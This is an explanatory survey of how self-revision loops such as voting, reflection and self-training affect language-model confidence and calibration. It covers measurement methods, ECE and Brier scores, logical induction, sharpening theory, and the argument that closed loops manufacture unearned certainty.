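# Risks of AI systems that raise their own confidence through self-revision

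## What a model's confidence is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that reads a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It writes by using those probabilities to pick one token after another. A self-revision loop is any procedure in which the model's own outputs change its later answers, its confidence or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In voting, which researchers call self-consistency, the model answers one question several times and keeps the most frequent answer. In reflection, it criticises its answer and writes a new one. In self-training, its answers serve as training examples for its next version.

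Each of these loops tends to make a model more certain and sometimes more accurate, but accuracy does not always rise enough to justify the extra confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, 2025) compared prompting and training versions of self-improvement and found that repeated rounds can lead to systematic overconfidence, with steadily rising calibration error. Judging such a result requires knowing how confidence was measured, because different ways of getting a confidence score from a model often disagree.

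### Four ways to read confidence

Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its answer being right. The most direct way to measure it uses the model's output probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher takes the probability of each option letter at the point where the answer should come and rescales these probabilities to sum to one, ignoring all other tokens. If the letters A to D get 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the confidence in A is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.6. Models also favor some letters regardless of the question, so Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, first subtract each letter's average log-probability over the whole test.

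Another measure, P(True), has the model judge its own answer. In the procedure described in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the researcher gives the model a prompt containing the question and the model's full response, asks whether the proposed answer is true or false, and records the probability of the token for "True".

Many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities, but a researcher can ask them to state their confidence as a percentage. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) request an option letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explain in the prompt that 25 means a random guess among four options. A researcher can also draw extra answers and count how many match the original, which gives a vote share. With three extra answers, this measure is coarse because it has only four possible values.

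These numbers can disagree because they measure different things. An output probability measures how likely the next token is. Once a model has written out its reasoning and ended with "therefore the answer should be", the letter it has settled on gets a probability close to 1, however bad the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they tried to compare token probabilities with stated confidence. A stated percentage is generated text and shares habits of human text, such as rounding. On one of their tests, 91.4% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five. A vote share measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, and a model can repeat a misconception as consistently as a fact.

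A model's reported confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers of two models fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent words. Scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and the rewording alone moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that models report higher confidence in their own answers than in identical ones from a user. This effect adds to the harm that instruction tuning does to calibration.

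### Scoring the numbers

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives 80% confidence, 80% turn out right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

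Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ their average confidence and $\bar{y}_b$ the fraction that are right. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

If a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and assigns each a confidence of 0.6, its confidence equals its accuracy and the ECE is 0. Each right answer contributes $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to the Brier score and each wrong one $0.6^2 = 0.36$, which averages to 0.24. If the model gave the same answers with a confidence of 0.9 each, the ECE would rise to 0.30 and the Brier score to 0.33. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not reveal the overconfidence, and anyone who relied on the 0.9 would expect 10 wrong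 answers but get 40.

The Brier score is hard to game because its expected value is lowest when the model reports an answer's true chance of being right. If that chance is $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. In the example, overconfidence adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the unavoidable 0.24. ECE is easier to interpret, but its value depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Small differences in ECE between papers mean little, partly because papers draw the bins differently. For example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers with exactly 100% confidence, and Meyer and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin.

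### Temperature and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model can be perfectly calibrated without it. If 60% of a model's answers are right and it gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the mistakes. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

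Temperature concerns the overall level of confidence. Before a model's raw scores $z_k$ become probabilities, the software divides them by a number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Lowering $T$ shifts probability to the most likely option without changing the ranking of the options, so the model's preferred answer stays the same. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how spread out the probabilities are, in units called nats. It is zero when one option has all the probability. If each question in the example has four options, and the three less likely ones share the remaining probability equally, a temperature of about 0.46 raises the top option's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers the entropy from 1.11 to 0.43 nats.

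Temperature and discrimination can change separately. The table uses the same 100 answers, 60 of them right, and adds a model that can distinguish 50 of its better answers from 50 of its worse ones.

| Confidence on the 100 answers | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on all | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on all | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 on fifty (40 right), 0.4 on fifty (20 right) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
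| The same two groups at almost 1.0 and at 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

Rescaling corrects both overconfident rows. Raising the temperature by the right amount returns 0.9 to 0.6, and the pair of almost 1.0 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.4. But no temperature turns a flat 0.6 into a useful ranking, because answers with identical scores still have identical scores after division. However, with more than two options, confidence in the leading answer also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the others, so applying one temperature to every question can change the ranking slightly. Sumit and colleagues found that this changed AUROC by less than 0.01, raising it for one model and lowering it for another.

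The same team tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode off. It answered 57.3% of 600 multiple-choice questions correctly with an average confidence of 96.3%, for an ECE of 0.391. The team fitted a single number, about 10.5, on half the questions, and dividing the model's scores by it lowered the ECE on the other half to 0.074. They then trained the model on its own answers for five rounds. Accuracy and AUROC barely changed, going from 0.573 to 0.567 and from 0.711 to 0.704, but confidence, measured from the calibrated starting point, ended 0.049 above accuracy. Because the model is so small, the size of that drift is weak evidence about frontier systems. But in any model, calibration can change without discrimination changing, because of how the two are calculated.

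No way of reading confidence is clearly best by these measures. On 99 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence ranked answers far better than vote share did. AUROC was 0.956 against 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash, and 0.937 against 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5. They worked without token probabilities, so they had to collect P(True) as a reported number. For DeepSeek it was too low, averaging 0.776 when 90.9% of the answers were right. Each model made only eight or nine mistakes, so these figures are rough. By contrast, *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) found that P(True) was consistently better calibrated than stated confidence in four small models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the best signal for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions depended on the measure, and all the differences were within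 the noise. A claim that a loop has raised or lowered a model's confidence is therefore incomplete without the method used to read that confidence.

### How well calibrated current models are

Michael and colleagues made the broadest recent measurement, testing 11 models on six sets of questions under a plan they registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, date from 2024 and 2025, so the nine-point gap is not an estimate for the systems of late 2026.

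Models were more overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that is probably more durable than the average. To vary difficulty while holding everything else constant, the team built a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and estimates how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. Models stated 34.2% for the one-year margin, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, when it was 92.0%. Some models had clearly memorised parts of the tables, but the pattern held when the team kept only answers with no sign of memorisation.

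*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same pattern in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and psychologists have long known of it in people. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so as questions get harder, confidence drops less than accuracy does. How much less depends on the model. On LifeEval, the five models sold as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models.

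Newer models do better on some tests, but the improvement is uneven. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini was more accurate (82.7% against 76.0%) but had the larger ECE. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent release, did worst at 0.367.

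Models of the same period can be overconfident or underconfident, even on an easy test. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values off charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated an average confidence of 89.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time.

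The gap between confidence and accuracy returns on harder material. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with images, and found all eight overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, but its stated confidence still exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted whether they would complete a task at a computer's command line, based only on the task's description. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set of tasks, every model lowered its prediction, but by less than its success rate fell, so the gaps widened by two or three points.

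Two measurements on extremely difficult questions look even worse, partly because of how the questions were chosen. The leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert questions, lists calibration errors from 20 to 89 points, with 39 for the most accurate model. The organisers accepted a question only if several leading models of the time had answered it incorrectly, which favours questions where those models were confidently wrong. Their error measure also squares the gaps before averaging, so it is not comparable with an ECE. The newest entry, Sonnet 5.5, has an accuracy of 46.1% but no calibration figure.

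The other case is research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. For the 87 that survived an audit, its average estimate of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem a 50% chance. Because the model kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, the list favoured those it had overestimated, which makes the gap between its confidence and its success rate larger than it would be on problems someone else had picked. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

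## The case that self-revision can earn certainty

A model learns nothing new about the world by revising its own answers. Defenders of self-revision argue that thinking can still justify greater confidence, and that a language model holds more knowledge than any one of its answers shows.

### Thinking without new evidence

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about logic. It gives the example of a person who knows which program a computer is running but is unsure of its output. The input might have depended on a coin toss that the person didn't see, or the program might report whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which the person hasn't worked out. Thinking can't reveal how the coin landed, but in the case of the digit, "reasoning in isolation can and should change our beliefs".

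Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In formal logic every statement implies a true one, so if the digit is even, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is even. A reasoner who follows the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before calculating anything. Philosophers call this unrealistic demand logical omniscience.

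The British statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and he later used the term dynamic probability for a probability that changes through thought alone. In chess, one of his examples, a player's estimate of the chance that a move wins can change as the player looks further ahead, although nothing on the board has moved.

Ian Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* adapted the probability rules to reasoners who haven't worked out every logical fact. The usual defence of the rules is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, known as a Dutch book. But a bookmaker can do the same to anyone who hasn't worked out some logical fact. Hacking therefore counted as possible anything the person does not yet know to be false. Someone who hasn't multiplied two numbers may then spread probability over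 many possible answers. Doing the calculation eliminates some of these, and the person becomes more confident in the others without breaking any rule.

Take 387 × 46. Suppose a reasoner starts with 101 candidate products and considers them equally likely, so its confidence in each is about 1%. It adds 387 × 40 to 387 × 6 and gets 17,802. If it makes a slip in one calculation out of five, and a slip is equally likely to land on any of the 100 wrong candidates, its confidence in 17,802 should now be 0.8. Next it subtracts 13 × 46 from 400 × 46, and then it multiplies 43 × 46 by nine. Both give 17,802 again. When $k$ calculations agree and their slips are independent, the odds that the answer is right are

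$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{k} m^{\,k-1}$$

where $r$ is the chance that one calculation is right (0.8) and $m$ is the number of wrong candidates (100). The odds are 4 to 1 after one calculation, 1,600 to 1 after two and 640,000 to 1 after three. Agreement counts for so much because independent slips rarely produce the same wrong number.

The reasoner is justified in being nearly certain, even though it has observed nothing. It should be less confident if the same mistake could affect all its calculations. For example, a reasoner that misreads 387 as 378 will get 17,388 by all three methods. If such a misreading accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points of error, three matching answers justify a confidence of only about 0.92.

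Hacking's rules allow the reasoner to be unsure, but they don't specify what its probabilities should be while the calculation is unfinished. Logical induction is an attempt to specify them. Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow "deductive process" publishes theorems day by day, while traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The paper gives an algorithm that qualifies as a logical inductor.

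A logical inductor learns patterns before it can prove them. If a very slow program only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor eventually assigns high probability to this for each new input, long before it could run the program. If no efficient method can predict a distant digit of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to that digit being a 7. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists other properties of logical inductors, including strong trust in their own reasoning.

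That trust comes with a constraint, which the 2016 paper calls "no expected net update". If $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ is the probability of a statement $\phi_n$ on day $n$, and $f(n)$ is a later day, then for large $n$

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\!\left[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\right]$$

A reasoner's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. The same rule holds in the multiplication example, where confidence in 17,802 is 0.80 after one calculation. A second, independent calculation has a 64% chance of agreeing, which would raise confidence to 0.999, and a 36% chance of disagreeing, which would lower it to 0.445, so the expected confidence is still 0.80.

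A reasoner therefore can't expect more thinking to raise its confidence in any particular answer, but it can expect to become more confident in whichever answer comes out ahead. If slips are independent, the leading answer is right about 80% of the time after one calculation and 93% after three. Average confidence in the leading answer also rises to 93%, and this added certainty is earned because accuracy rises with it.

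It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Until then, even a good reasoner can look badly calibrated. For example, if a billion statements all depend on one unpredictable digit, 50% is the right probability for each, but either all of them will be true or all will be false.

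More importantly, a logical inductor gets feedback from outside itself. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes the basic idea as a prediction market that pays out when a formal theorem prover proves a statement. Those proofs require no observation of the world, but they are reliable in a way that a language model's written reasoning is not. The theory shows that computation can justify greater confidence when a dependable process settles some of the questions, but not that a model's judgment of its own work is dependable enough.

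### Knowledge that one answer does not show

A language model's answer is one sample from the many it could have given. An unlucky early token can make the answer wrong even when the model would have got it right on another try. If the model can then recognise the mistake, it can use knowledge it already had to correct the answer.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether models can recognise their own mistakes. Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters answered trivia questions, completed stories, did arithmetic, solved school mathematics problems and wrote short programs. Each model then estimated P(True), the probability that its own answer was correct.

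The largest model's P(True) scores separated many of its right answers from its wrong ones. On each type of task, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than the model's answers overall. Larger models were better at judging their answers, and the team took the results as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. Reflection methods such as Self-Refine are meant to exploit that gap between checking and answering.

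The model's judgments improved again when it saw many of its own sampled answers before rating one of them. This directly supports the defenders' view, because the extra samples contained nothing from outside the model. From them, the model could see which other answers it also considered plausible. Self-consistency voting uses the same information.

The team also trained models to predict, from the question alone, what fraction of their sampled answers would be right. This prediction, called P(IK) for "I know", rose when the prompt included a relevant source text or a useful hint. A model trained on trivia could also partly predict which mathematics and programming questions it would get right, although its probabilities there were poorly calibrated. To check whether models were only learning which questions are hard for everyone, the team compared two models of similar ability with different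 training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so P(IK) partly measured self-knowledge, but the effect was small.

But the study also found that the models tended to overrate the plausibility of their own answers, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later found with newer models. The models' P(True) scores were less well calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples. Most of the tests used models that had not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

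Later work shows that a model's reports about its own knowledge can be wrong in either direction. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly names lignite when asked for the brown, fibrous type of coal, but says it doesn't know when the same question begins with "Do you know the answer?" In another example, the model says it doesn't know when asked directly, but makes up a detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knows. Additional training made the model consistent in both cases. These individual examples don't show how common the problem is.

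A defender of self-revision can accept much of this misreporting. A loop can choose the best of several answers if it ranks them correctly, whatever its absolute level of confidence. Models can be much better at ranking answers than at setting that level. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave Khaitan and colleagues estimates for open conjectures that were far too high but still ranked the problems usefully.

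### Sharpening

A model can do better by choosing among many answers, and training can make that benefit permanent. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a theory of how this works. They accept the objection from information theory that processing data cannot add information to it, so a model that trains on its own output cannot gain knowledge it didn't have. In their view, self-improvement extracts knowledge that is present but hard to reach, which makes it "a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one".

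It can be hard for a model to find the answer it gives the highest probability. Suppose it starts its answer with token A with probability 0.6 and with token B with probability 0.4. After A, it divides its probability equally among three continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.2. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, chooses A and misses the most likely answer. For long answers, no known efficient method finds the most likely one in every case. But the model can easily compute the probability of any answer it is given.

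The theory uses that likelihood as the judge. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model's reward to itself, and the response it most prefers, are

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x), \qquad y^\star(x) = \arg\max_y \; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Sharpening moves probability onto $y^\star$. Huang and colleagues call a new model $\hat\pi$ $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

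$$\Pr_{x}\!\left[\hat\pi\big(y^\star(x) \mid x\big) \ge 1-\delta\right] \ge 1-\epsilon$$

The new model gives its predecessor's top-ranked response a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. A probability just above one half is enough for greedy decoding to find that response, provided there is only one top-ranked response.

The simplest way to sharpen a model is to sample $N$ responses to each of many prompts, keep the most likely response to each, and train the model to produce the ones kept. A single draw from the trained model then does the work that used to take $N$ draws. This can succeed only if the favourite turns up among the samples, and a quantity called the coverage coefficient measures how hard that is:

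$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

The fraction is the average number of draws needed for the favourite to appear. With a probability of 0.2, it takes five draws on average, and 50 draws will almost certainly include it. With a probability of 0.01, it takes 100 draws on average, and 50 draws will miss it about 60% of the time. If half the prompts have the first probability and half have the second, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 52.5.

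Huang and colleagues prove that the total number of samples $m$ that this method needs is at most of the order of

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^{2}}\right)$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of models that training could produce and $\rho$ is the allowed chance of failure. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their likelihoods needs a number that grows almost in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. For long responses the coefficient can be astronomically large, because it may grow exponentially with length. The condition becomes milder if training can aim for any response that is nearly as likely as the favourite.

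Reinforcement learning can deliberately search for responses that the model rarely tries. The paper proves that this removes the dependence on coverage for some mathematically simple families of models, provided that the model's most probable response is clearly more probable than the second most probable. But the search only makes the most probable response easier to find and doesn't affect whether it is correct.

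Sharpening can make a model more accurate but also overconfident. Suppose a model gives its top response to each of 100 questions a probability of 0.5. On 70 questions the top response is right and every other response is wrong. On the other 30 the top response is wrong, and the right responses have a combined probability of 0.2. A single sampled response is right 41% of the time. After complete sharpening the model always gives its top response, so it is right 70% of the time. This large gain requires no outside information. But the model's confidence in its top responses has gone from too low (0.5) to too high (1), since only 70% of them are right. On the 30 questions where the top response is wrong, the model's chance of giving a right answer has dropped from 20% to zero.

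In theory, sharpening improves a model's answers under certain conditions, but the model's final confidence may still be wrong. To get both better answers and accurate confidence, a developer would have to stop sharpening early or correct the confidence afterwards, and would need to know how often the model's preferred answers are right.

The experiments support the mechanism, with exceptions. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question from small or older models, including Phi-3.5-Mini, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, and kept the most likely one. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Against greedy decoding, a much tougher comparison, every model improved on at least one task, but not all. They then trained two models on the responses they had kept. Accuracy relative to greedy decoding rose by 19.2% for Phi-3.5-Mini on competition mathematics,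 but by only 1.8% on school mathematics. For Mistral-7B on competition mathematics, the gain was 8.9% (±5.6). These figures probably overstate the gains, because the team chose combinations that already looked promising and reported the best point in each training run.

Taking more samples sometimes reduced accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B was so weak at some tasks that the likelihood it assigned to a response was a poor guide to quality. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5's most likely responses were short and skipped the reasoning needed to get the answer.

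In the same experiments, 50 samples almost always included at least one right answer. This is encouraging for the mathematics problems, but it means little for the true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, where 50 random guesses would do as well. Stronger models probably assign good answers more probability before sharpening, so sharpening them would take less computation. These experiments can't show how often the answers that late-2026 systems rate most probable are right on questions that are difficult for them.

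### The assumption behind the case

All of these arguments hold only if a model's more confident answers are more likely to be correct on the questions at hand. Huang and colleagues call it a "tacit assumption" that the most likely response is a useful form of hidden knowledge. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rely on the same idea in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, where they train models with their own certainty as the only reward. Test-time reinforcement learning also relies on it, because it rewards a model for giving the answer it gives most often. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that training signals become more vulnerable to miscalibration and correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence.

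Confidence has to track correctness among answers to the same question, because a loop chooses between those answers. A model can get a good AUROC over a whole test just by being more confident on easy questions, even if it is more confident in a wrong answer than a right one on every hard question. The small Qwen model that Sumit and colleagues trained on its own answers ranked them well above chance over the whole test, but the training did not raise its accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that right responses had higher likelihoods than wrong ones for every model and task they examined, but they pooled responses to different questions, so some of that difference may come from easy questions. They also found that the likeliest of 50 responses beats a random one, which is better evidence because it compares responses to the same question.

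A researcher could test the assumption for a particular kind of question with an answer key that the model had no part in writing. The researcher would sample many answers to each question and look at the questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If the model is at least as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, the assumption is false for that kind of question, and a loop that follows the model's confidence will make it more certain without making it more accurate.

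## The case that a closed loop only manufactures certainty

The test just described needs an answer key, which a closed loop lacks. Voting, self-criticism and training on the model's own answers all work the same way whether the model's most probable answers are right or wrong. Critics conclude that the certainty these loops add comes from the procedure, not from the facts.

### Confidence that rises on schedule

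A logical inductor expects almost no net change in its confidence. For an ordinary Bayesian, a reasoner who updates by the rules of conditional probability, the exact version takes one line to prove. Let $A$ be the claim that a certain answer is right, and let $S$ be whatever the loop is about to produce, such as a critique or a set of votes. By the law of total probability,

$$P(A) = \sum_s P(S=s)\,P(A \mid S=s) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(A \mid S)\big]$$

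Here $P(A \mid S=s)$ is the reasoner's confidence in $A$ after seeing result $s$. The sum weights each possible future confidence by its probability, which gives the confidence the reasoner expects to end up with. This equals its current confidence. Statisticians call this the martingale property, after a term for fair games, in which a gambler's expected wealth after a bet equals the wealth before it.

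Suppose a model is 60% confident in an answer and then writes a critique of it. Three critiques in four are favourable and raise its confidence to 70%. Its average confidence after the critique should still be 60%, so an unfavourable critique must lower it to 30% (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6). If confidence instead stays at 60% after an unfavourable critique, the average rises to 67.5%, and nothing the model has learned accounts for the extra 7.5 points. A loop that raises confidence every time is worse, because its operator could have added the increase without running the loop.

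Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test of this property. They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to make up the rest. The invented patients add no information about the drug, so the model's prediction for the next real patient, averaged over many such inventions, should not change. The team ran this kind of check on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using simple artificial data. Predictions held steady over short runs of self-generated data but drifted over longer ones in some settings, which the team calls "introspective hallucinations". These models are old, and continuing a series of data points differs from reasoning about a question, so the result shows only that the property can fail. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*,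 report a related failure in later models, where the models' initial judgments predicted how further reasoning would change them.

The martingale property does not stop a reasoner from becoming less uncertain overall. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, use a companion result to test whether people and markets overreact to news. If $p_0$ is the present probability and $p_1$ the later one, a Bayesian's beliefs satisfy

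$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_1-p_0)^2\big] = p_0(1-p_0) - \mathbb{E}\big[p_1(1-p_1)\big]$$

The left side measures how far beliefs move, and the right side how much uncertainty falls. When the reasoner multiplying 387 by 46 does a second calculation, its confidence in 17,802 goes from 0.80 to either 0.999 or 0.445. Both sides of the equation come to 0.071. A reasoner whose beliefs move more, on average, than its uncertainty falls is overreacting. In the team's experiment, people treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong as they were.

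The martingale property applies to a reasoner's own expectations about its future confidence, so someone who knows more may still be able to predict a change. Suppose a model gives its answers 50% confidence and 70% of them are right. Anyone who knows this can predict that a good loop will raise the model's confidence, and the rise will make it better calibrated. A predictable rise therefore shows that either the starting confidence or the update was wrong, and critics need an answer key to tell which.

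### Information that a loop cannot add

Information theory gives the critics a limit that doesn't depend on how the model handles its confidence. A model's knowledge reaches its outputs through a chain:

$$W \rightarrow D \rightarrow \theta \rightarrow Y$$

$W$ stands for the facts, $D$ for the training data, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $Y$ for its outputs. An arrow means that each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The mutual information between the facts and any other item $X$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about the facts, $I(W;X) = H(W) - H(W \mid X)$, where $H$ is entropy. The data processing inequality states that this quantity can't increase along the chain:

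$$I(W;D) \ge I(W;\theta) \ge I(W;Y)$$

The proof expands the information that the weights and outputs jointly carry in two ways:

$$I(W;\theta) + I(W;Y \mid \theta) = I(W;Y) + I(W;\theta \mid Y)$$

Someone who already has the weights learns nothing more about the facts from the outputs, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative. Therefore $I(W;\theta) \ge I(W;Y)$, and the same steps work for every other link.

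A new model trained only on the outputs can't gain more information than they contain. If it starts from the old weights, as is usual, it may keep information that the outputs didn't show, but it still can't have more than the old weights contained. Suppose a model is right about 90% of a large set of yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to go either way, and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It has 0.37 nats of information about each fact, out of a possible 0.69. If successors learn only from their predecessors' answers, and each round of copying flips one answer in ten at random, accuracy falls to 82% after one round and about 76% after two. The information falls to 0.22 and then 0.14 nats. With perfect copying it stays at 0.37. In both cases, the models can state 100% confidence without violating the inequality, although an average confidence above 90% could never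 be justified.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls a self-training loop "information-closed" when everything in it comes from the current model and internal randomness. Fresh human data, feedback from an environment, or a fixed verifier that doesn't depend on the model's current state would open the loop. Outside information can also enter unnoticed. If a developer tests the model against an answer key after every round and keeps the best version, the key has influenced which model was kept, even if the model never trained on it.

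A model that grades its own work can get worse at judging as well as lose knowledge. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* describes an experiment in which a judge model had to infer the grading criteria from the conversation instead of receiving them. Its judgments got worse during training even though the answers it graded stayed the same, so a change in the answers can't explain the decline. This result comes from one training variant.

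### Counting the same evidence again

Double counting is the most direct way for a loop to create confidence that it hasn't earned. Suppose a model starts with odds of 3 to 2 that its answer is right, which is 60%. It then writes out an argument that is twice as likely to appear when the answer is right as when it is wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 2, giving 3 to 1, or 75%. On the next pass the model reads its argument again and treats it as new support. The odds double to 6 to 1, and confidence rises to 86%. After the argument has counted five times, the odds are

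$$\frac{3}{2} \times 2^5 = 48$$

to 1, and confidence is 98%. But the second reading deserved a factor of 1, because once the argument exists, a copy of it is just as likely to turn up whether the answer is right or wrong. Of 100 answers in this position, 25 will be wrong, while the stated confidence implies two.

A system that counts the same argument more than once, and so moves from 60% to 98% confidence, scores worse than if it had ignored the argument. If 75% of its answers are right, stating 98% earns a Brier score of 0.240, where lower is better. Staying at 60% earns 0.210, and stating 75% earns 0.188.

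Lowering the temperature is a form of double counting. If a model counts its whole opinion $k$ times, including the opinion it started with, each option's probability becomes

$$p_i^{(k)} = \frac{p_i^{\,k}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,k}}$$

which is what a temperature of $1/k$ produces. With two options at 60% and 40%, counting five times raises the leader to 88%. Repeating a calculation is different from rereading one, because each new calculation could have come out differently.

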